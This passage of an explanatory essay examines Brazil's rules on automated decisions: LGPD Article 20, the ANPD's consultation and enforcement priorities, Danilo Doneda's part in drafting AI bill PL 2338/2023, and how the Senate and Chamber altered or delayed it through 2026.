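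If she does suspect the model, she can ask the bank for the data it holds about her and correct any errors, but that won't help here because the address is right. She can then ask for the criteria and procedure. A useful answer would tell her that the model weighed her address heavily and her income lightly. The bank can probably withhold the exact formula, but trade secrecy could less easily justify concealing that her address counted against her at all. Credit law supports her request, as the Superior Court of Justice has recognised since 2015 that consumers have a right to ask which personal information went into a credit score and where it came from.

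She can also demand a review, the right that best fits her problem. She can point to her payslips and argue that the model scored her based on her neighbours. The bank must reconsider, but it doesn't have to lend, and the LGPD does not expressly require a human reviewer. If the bank cites trade secrets and refuses to explain its decision, she can complain to the ANPD, which may audit the model for discrimination. An audit could help future applicants even if she never gets her loan.

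Now suppose an employee approves each refusal before the bank sends it. The employee sees a score and a recommendation, handles several hundred applications a day and has never overruled the model. The bank could argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated, so Article 20 does not apply. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would lose her right to review, even though the employee's approval did nothing for her.

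In guidance that Wimmer and Doneda discuss, European data protection authorities hold that a company cannot escape the European rule through merely symbolic human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The LGPD has no equivalent definition, but the same test makes sense in Brazil, since otherwise any company could avoid Article 20 by adding a token human approval step.

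The test is hard to apply. Wimmer and Doneda give several reasons why even a conscientious employee may add little. The system may be too opaque for anyone to spot a mistake, or there may be too many cases to examine. Because people widely believe that machines are more accurate, employees also have to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it. A regulator would therefore need to see how long employees spend on each case and how often they change the result, which is evidence the applicant cannot access.

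### Informational due process

Bruno Bioni and Pedro Martins address these problems through the idea of informational due process, in a short essay from the collection *Proteção de dados* (Bioni, 2022). Due process traditionally requires an authority that judges people to give them notice, reasons and a chance to answer. Informational due process extends such guarantees to people judged through their data. In the loan case, the bank would have to tell the applicant that a model had assessed her, give her the grounds for the result and let her contest them before someone able to change it.

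Bioni and Martins ask in their title whether this leap in theory is necessary. A sceptic could argue that existing rules suffice. The Constitution already guarantees a hearing and a full defence in judicial and administrative proceedings, the Consumer Code lets consumers inspect their credit files, and Article 20 provides for explanation and review. On this view, a new doctrine would rename powers that judges already have and create disputes about its meaning.

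The objection is strong when a public body makes the decision. Someone who loses a welfare benefit because of an algorithm can rely on the ordinary guarantees of administrative procedure. The objection is weaker when a bank decides, because a loan application is not an administrative proceeding and Article 20 leaves two gaps. People must ask for review, which they can't do if they don't know about the decision, and the right may disappear if an employee gives the decision token approval. Informational due process would be most useful for closing those gaps, but a clear ANPD rule on notice and token human involvement would probably help applicants sooner than a doctrine that courts have to develop case by case.

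Doneda and colleagues had called for something similar in 2018, without using the term. They wrote that automated decisions threaten fundamental rights unless they meet certain standards, including transparency, participation by the person affected and the correction of faulty data. Bioni and Martins share this idea but did not necessarily take it from him.

### The ANPD's consultation

The ANPD opened a consultation on AI and the review of automated decisions on 6 November 2024. It first set a deadline of 5 December, and ANPD (2024) then announced a 50-day extension to 24 January 2025. The staff asked fifteen questions. Most concerned the use of personal data to train and run AI systems, including whether companies could rely on consent or legitimate interest, but questions 10 to 12 dealt directly with Article 20:

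- What does the right to review require, which decisions count as solely automated, and which interests matter?
- When might human review be necessary?
- What must a company disclose, and when do trade secrets excuse it from doing so?

In a technical note of 3 April 2025, ANPD (2025) summarised the replies from 124 participants. Half were individuals, a quarter were private companies, and most of the rest were non-profit organisations. Seventy said they were answering on behalf of an organisation that processes personal data, so a new rule would bind many of those who replied.

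Participants broadly agreed that Article 20 gives people a right to review and that explanations should be in plain language. Many thought a person needs to understand the reasoning behind a decision but not necessarily its technical workings. The staff also recorded agreement that an employee must do more than endorse the algorithm's result. One contributor, however, argued that a decision falls outside Article 20 whenever a qualified person reviews the output and makes the final choice. This could create a loophole if the person does not review the output closely.

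Participants disagreed most about human review. Opponents argued that lawmakers had deliberately removed it, that it could make some businesses unviable, and that human reviewers are biased too. Supporters wanted it for decisions with serious effects or where someone suspects discrimination, and a few wanted it for any decision that affects a person's life. The staff report agreement that human review is necessary when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, but disagreement over whether it is compulsory. Presumably many participants thought it was good practice but did not want a legal duty. The staff seldom say how many people held each view, so their note is a better guide to the arguments than to how much support each had.

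Participants also disagreed about steps that come before the final decision. If a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank employee then uses it, two contributors would let the applicant challenge the score itself, while others said that such intermediate steps affect nobody. The first position seems right where the score largely determines the outcome. If a bank lets a chatbot accept or refuse loans, the applicant has received a decision, even though some participants argued that generative AI never makes decisions in the legal sense because it only predicts the next word.

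The technology industry association Brasscom (2025) asked the ANPD to define its terms first and distinguish AI models from AI systems and from complex systems in general. Precise terms would help, but Article 20 does not mention AI. A lender can automatically refuse someone a loan using a simple points table in a spreadsheet, and a definition built around advanced AI could leave that person unprotected. Other participants wanted the ANPD to wait for Congress to finish the AI bill.

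The technical note does not cite Doneda, Wimmer or his other co-authors. Its questions about Article 20 resemble those Wimmer and Doneda asked in 2021: what "solely" means, which interests count and when a human is needed. Their article could have influenced the ANPD's work through Wimmer, who held a position there. But anyone who reads Article 20 alongside European law will arrive at much the same questions, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

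### From authority to agency

The consultation's results were meant to inform a rule that the ANPD has been considering for years. AI was item 17 on its regulatory agenda for 2023–2024 and became item 7 on the agenda for 2025–2026. The April 2025 note was material for that project and did not commit the ANPD to a position. In October 2025 the ANPD invited comments on revising the agenda, and it published some of them in *Contribuições no Documento Opine* (2025).

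A provisional measure of September 2025 turned the ANPD from an authority into an agency. This brings it closer to the independent supervisor that Doneda had advocated since 2006, though he had died almost three years before the measure and many others had campaigned for a stronger regulator. The change also affects how the ANPD plans its work. In the draft resolution for its next agenda, it relies on the general law on regulatory agencies and includes impact analysis and public consultation as stages of rule-making.

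The new agency has also made the subject an enforcement priority. A staff note by ANPD (2025) proposes four themes for inspections in 2026 and 2027: people's rights over their data, children online, processing by public bodies, and AI with other emerging technologies. A complaint about an automated credit refusal could fall under the first theme or the last. Inspectors can investigate it without waiting for a new regulation because Article 20 is already in force.

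In May 2026 the ANPD's regulatory department proposed a public consultation on the agenda for 2027–2028 (ANPD, 2026). One suggestion for that agenda would give children and adolescents ways to contest automated decisions and profiling. None of these planning documents defines "solely" or specifies who must carry out a review. Freire, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Implicações do uso de inteligência artificial à proteção de dados pessoais*, likewise find that unclear definitions could keep the rights to explanation and review from working in practice. For now, a bank that receives a request under Article 20 must decide both points itself, and an applicant who disagrees must go to the ANPD or to court.

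## The AI bill: Doneda's part in the draft and what became of it

Some participants in the ANPD's consultation wanted the agency to wait for the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which would give people rights against AI systems in general. The Commission of Jurists, on which Doneda served in the last year of his life, drafted the first version of the bill.

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the Commission in February 2022. The Senate had three AI bills before it, including one from the Chamber of Deputies, and wanted a single text to replace them. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member Commission. Laura Schertel Mendes was the rapporteur, and Bruno Bioni, Miriam Wimmer and Claudia Lima Marques were also members, so Doneda was working with several old collaborators.

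### Doneda's subgroup

The Commission initially had 120 days, which the Senate later doubled. According to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the Commission held twelve public panels over four days in April and May, with more than fifty speakers, and received 102 written submissions. An international seminar followed in June. Doneda moderated the panel on bias and discrimination, as Senado Federal's record of that hearing shows, and co-moderated another on civil liability.

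On 18 May the members split the drafting among five subgroups, each with a coordinator:

- **Concepts and principles:** Clara Iglesias Keller
- **Rights and governance rules:** Miriam Wimmer
- **Grades of risk and impact assessment:** Bruno Bioni
- **Measures to encourage innovation:** Mariana Valente
- **Supervision and enforcement:** Danilo Doneda

Mendes told the Commission on 1 December that each subgroup had proposed particular chapters, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). Chapter VIII of the draft has the same title as Doneda's subgroup, so he probably led work on its first version. The final report doesn't identify who wrote the chapter, which also contains rules on supervised trials of new technology and on copyright that fit Valente's subject better than Doneda's.

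Under Chapter VIII, the government would choose an authority to write detailed rules, inspect AI systems and hear complaints that a company had failed to resolve. The authority could suspend a system or fine a company up to 2% of its group's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. The LGPD, which Doneda knew well, as did most of the people around him, sets the same percentage and cap.

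The chapter does not require the authority to be independent, although Doneda had argued for independent supervision since 2006. The Constitution lets only the president propose new federal bodies, and President Michel Temer had vetoed the first version of the ANPD on that ground in 2018. The jurists may have left the choice to the government to avoid the same problem.

### What Doneda said in March 2022

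At the first meeting, on 30 March, each member had about three minutes to speak. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) contains Doneda's remarks in full. He praised Brazil's record with the Marco Civil, its 2014 law on internet use, and with the LGPD. But he warned that it would be risky to treat an AI law as the next in the series, because AI lacked the settled concepts and years of debate behind the earlier laws. He advised the Commission to look for the topics on which effective rules were urgent, possible or at least plausible.

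Doneda compared AI to the Golem, the creature of Jewish legend that people made to serve them and that could outgrow their control. His own concern was that people who entrust fundamental decisions to automated mechanisms risk mechanising the human element. He expected this to reduce human control, devalue human skills, weaken self-determination and worsen prejudice. He said the Commission should therefore stress the "centrality of the human element" wherever necessary. He thought AI might be necessary, and he wanted rules that made it easier to adopt by reducing the risks and giving companies legal certainty.

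Bioni read part of this passage aloud on 6 December, two days after Doneda's death, and the final report quotes it at the end of its explanatory statement. Both quotations omit Doneda's last clause, which placed legal certainty "within the centrality of the human element". They also omit his warning about the LGPD, so they don't show how cautious he had been about extending his own field's methods to AI.

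Bioni told the meeting that this humanism was central to the text, and the draft's first foundation is indeed the centrality of the human person. But Cueva had already listed human-centred values among the accepted international principles at the March meeting, before Doneda spoke. Doneda gave the Commission a memorable way to express the idea, but it would very likely have been in the draft without him.

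### How the Commission credited him

The members approved the report unanimously on 1 December, when Doneda was too ill to attend. Mendes thanked him for teaching them always to put the human being first, and Fabrício da Mota Alves called him a foundation stone of the whole effort. The Commission's condolence note, which Cueva signed on 5 December, calls his participation in shaping the Marco Civil and the LGPD decisive and his contributions to the Commission indispensable. It describes him as an ever-present and active member but names no particular contribution.

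The tributes on 6 December, recorded in that day's *Notas Taquigráficas* (Senado Federal, 2022), are only a little more specific. Cueva recalled that Doneda had led a subgroup and been very active throughout. Five days earlier, Filipe Medon had said that he took part in subgroup discussions with Doneda, so he saw the work directly. Mendes insisted that the report was the collective work of everyone involved, not hers, which is a good reason not to credit even Chapter VIII to one person.

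### Rights, risks and duties

Mendes described three pillars. The first was a list of rights for people affected by AI. The second sorted systems by risk, banning a few uses and listing others as high-risk. The third set duties for the companies and public bodies that supply or operate AI. Every system would need some transparency and care with data, while high-risk systems would also need documentation, testing, human oversight and an impact assessment with public conclusions.

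The draft uses the term "affected person" throughout without defining it. The LGPD protects the data subject, the individual whom the data are about. These are often the same person, as when a bank scores a loan applicant. But if a city uses anonymous traffic and call records to decide where ambulances wait, a resident of a district that gets fewer ambulances is affected even though the system holds no data about her. The LGPD gives her little help, but the draft would at least let her ask for an explanation. Conversely, someone whose photograph helped train a model is a data subject but may never be affected by anything the model does.

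Several of the rights build on Article 20 of the LGPD, which covers only solely automated decisions, but also apply to partly automated decisions, predictions and recommendations. A company could therefore no longer avoid them by having an employee approve each result. The explanatory statement calls this protection informational due process, the idea that Bioni and Martins had defended. The draft also restores human review, unless the operator proves that such review is impossible.

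The draft is narrower than Article 20 in one respect, because a person could contest a result only if it had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. This threshold is close to the European one. People would keep their Article 20 right, because the draft preserves rights under other laws.

The draft's grades of risk draw more on the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022. Cueva mentioned the Act's risk-based approach at the first meeting. The draft also follows the Act in banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and in listing what a human overseer must be able to do, including avoid trusting the machine too much. But the European proposal dealt mainly with the duties of suppliers and users of AI, and did not give affected individuals a set of rights comparable to the draft's.

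Two provisions resemble Doneda's own writing more closely and are probably the clearest traces of his thinking in the draft. Article 11 requires meaningful human involvement and a final human decision where the effects would be hard to reverse or could endanger life. Wimmer and Doneda had argued in 2021 that reviewing a decision afterwards is of little use against irreversible harm. Article 9 lets people contest inferences that fail to take proper account of their individuality, a problem very close to the "injustice by generalisation" that Doneda, Mendes and their co-authors criticised in 2018. But both provisions are in the chapter on rights. Wimmer coordinated the subgroup on rights and Mendes oversaw the whole text, so either of them could have brought in an idea they had developed with him.

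### What the Senate changed

Pacheco introduced the Commission's text as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. A Senate committee, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, revised it, and the Senate passed the new version on 10 December 2024. The biggest change for individuals was that the rights to explanation, contestation and human review now applied only to high-risk systems. Mendes had stressed in 2022 that the rights in the Commission's text applied whatever a system's level of risk. The Senate kept that rule for the rights to data protection, non-discrimination and information about the use of AI.

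| | Commission's draft, 2022 | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights | Affected persons | Affected persons and groups |
| Explanation | Any AI decision, prediction or recommendation affecting the person | High-risk systems |
| Contestation | Results with relevant legal effects or significant impact | High-risk systems |
| Human review | Same results, unless review is provably impossible | High-risk systems, with allowance for context, risk and the state of technology |
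| Credit scoring | Listed as high-risk | No separate entry on the high-risk list |
| Authority | One that the government would choose | The ANPD, coordinating other regulators |

Under the 2022 draft, the woman whom a bank refused a loan because of her address would have been told beforehand that a model would assess her. She could have asked for the main factors in the refusal, and the bank would have had fifteen days to answer, with one extension allowed. The answer would have explained the decision in her own case and, where appropriate, how much weight each criterion carried. She could then have argued that the model ignored her individual circumstances and asked for a person to reconsider, though none of this would have guaranteed her the loan.

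Under the Senate text, she must first show that the bank's model is high-risk. The list includes systems that control access to essential private services, so she could argue that credit is such a service. The bank would presumably reply that the Commission had listed credit separately and the Senate had left it out. If the bank won, she would still have a right to know she was dealing with AI and a right not to be discriminated against, but she would have to rely on Article 20 for an explanation and a review. The change is a serious loss of protection for the kind of decision that Doneda and his colleagues had used as a main example.

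The Senate also changed the rules on compensation. The Commission had proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, so the victim would not need to prove fault, and presumed fault for the rest. At the hearing on 13 May 2022, Anderson Schreiber, a civil lawyer at UERJ, had argued that existing law could already handle most cases and that AI had too many uses for a single regime. Doneda, the moderator, said that the link between risk and liability needed more study and that other tools could also deal with risk, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that hearing. The 2024 text mostly relies on the existing Consumer Code and Civil Code, which is closer to Schreiber's position.

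### Cost, rights and the data protection model

Opponents of detailed regulation made their case while the Commission was taking public input. Ana Paula Bialer, a lawyer in private practice, wanted the law to state principles without spelling out rights. Ricardo Campos, who taught in Frankfurt, saw no need for Brazil to be the first country to regulate AI. Later, as the Senate debated the bill, the National Confederation of Industry argued that its burdens would hold back innovation. A start-up selling a tool to screen job applicants, for instance, would have to pay for tests and an impact assessment before it knew whether anyone wanted the product.

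The Commission responded by making duties heavier as risk increased and letting the authority set simpler conditions for small companies and start-ups. This seems a reasonable way to limit the cost. But the explanatory statement denies that there is any trade-off between protecting rights and creating economic value. Ana Frazão, a member of the Commission, had told her colleagues in March that regulating AI meant managing a series of trade-offs. She was right, because a bank that must pay people to review refusals will lend more slowly or charge more. Congress has to decide whether fairer treatment is worth slower or more expensive loans.

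Civil society groups worried more that the law would be ineffective. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the Recife research institute IP.rec, pointed out at the hearings that the Chamber's earlier AI bill contained no sanctions. Rafael Zanatta wanted positive obligations. When the Senate passed its version, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, supported having a law but criticised the concessions. One concession, which helped win over opposition senators, removed the systems that select and recommend social media content from the high-risk list. The coalition had a good argument, since these systems affect very large numbers of people, but Gomes needed a majority to pass any protections at all.

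Andriei Gutierrez, of the digital business association camara-e.net, made a different objection at the hearings. He said that AI is a technology and not a fundamental right, so the model Brazil had used for data protection might not suit it. Doneda had given a similar warning in March, though for a different reason. The Commission had close ties to the data protection field. Doneda, Wimmer and Bioni led three of its five subgroups, and Mendes was rapporteur. Medon replied that the draft regulated AI's interactions with people and not the technology itself. That is true of the high-risk list, which classifies systems by their use. It is less convincing for self-driving cars or the control of a power grid, where engineering failures may matter more than the problems a data protection lawyer would look for.

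Critics also complained that the Commission, which was writing rules about discrimination, lacked racial diversity. The Commission invited speakers from different regions and racial backgrounds, and Doneda's panel on bias included Sílvio Almeida and Tarcízio Silva, who both work on racism. The explanatory statement treats racism as a central feature of Brazilian inequality, and the draft adopts definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from an inter-American convention. These steps improved the text, but the invited speakers had no vote on it. The members all served as jurists, although Juliano Maranhão said at the first meeting that the subject needed computer scientists, engineers and social scientists. Experts from those fields could also speak at the hearings but not vote.

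### The ANPD's place in the bill

The ANPD published two opinions on the bill in 2023. It proposed itself as the central authority, arguing that AI systems use personal data so often that a separate AI regulator would interpret the same situations differently from the ANPD. Other regulators would continue to oversee their own sectors and meet in a forum, and there would also be an advisory council. The Senate adopted much of this plan.

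The case for the ANPD is strong for credit, hiring and welfare benefits, where the same refusal could fall under both laws. The case is weaker for medical devices or vehicles, so the plan depends on how well the ANPD and the specialist regulators cooperate. The ANPD also had an institutional interest in the outcome. Doneda died before the ANPD published its opinions, and he did not say in his March 2022 remarks which body should supervise AI.

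### In the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee in 2025, which held hearings through the year. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, still hoped for a committee vote by the 9th and a full house vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On the 9th he postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the text was unfinished and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still preparing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. An agreement with the Senate would save time, because the Senate has to consider any changes the Chamber makes.

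By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, which had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The bill apparently had not moved by early December, when Motta was promising a vote on a separate bill about large technology companies (RedeTV!, *Líderes apontam resistência a PL das big techs, mas Hugo Motta promete*, 2026).

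Deputies have meanwhile advanced narrower bills. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved one that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. This would change little for personal data, since the LGPD already applies regardless of the technology a company uses.

Another bill could do more for the woman refused a loan. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the same committee approved a text on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. If it became law, bank customers could get the human reviewer that the 2019 veto denied them without waiting for the general AI bill. A consumer law would probably not help a job applicant rejected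 by an employer's software.
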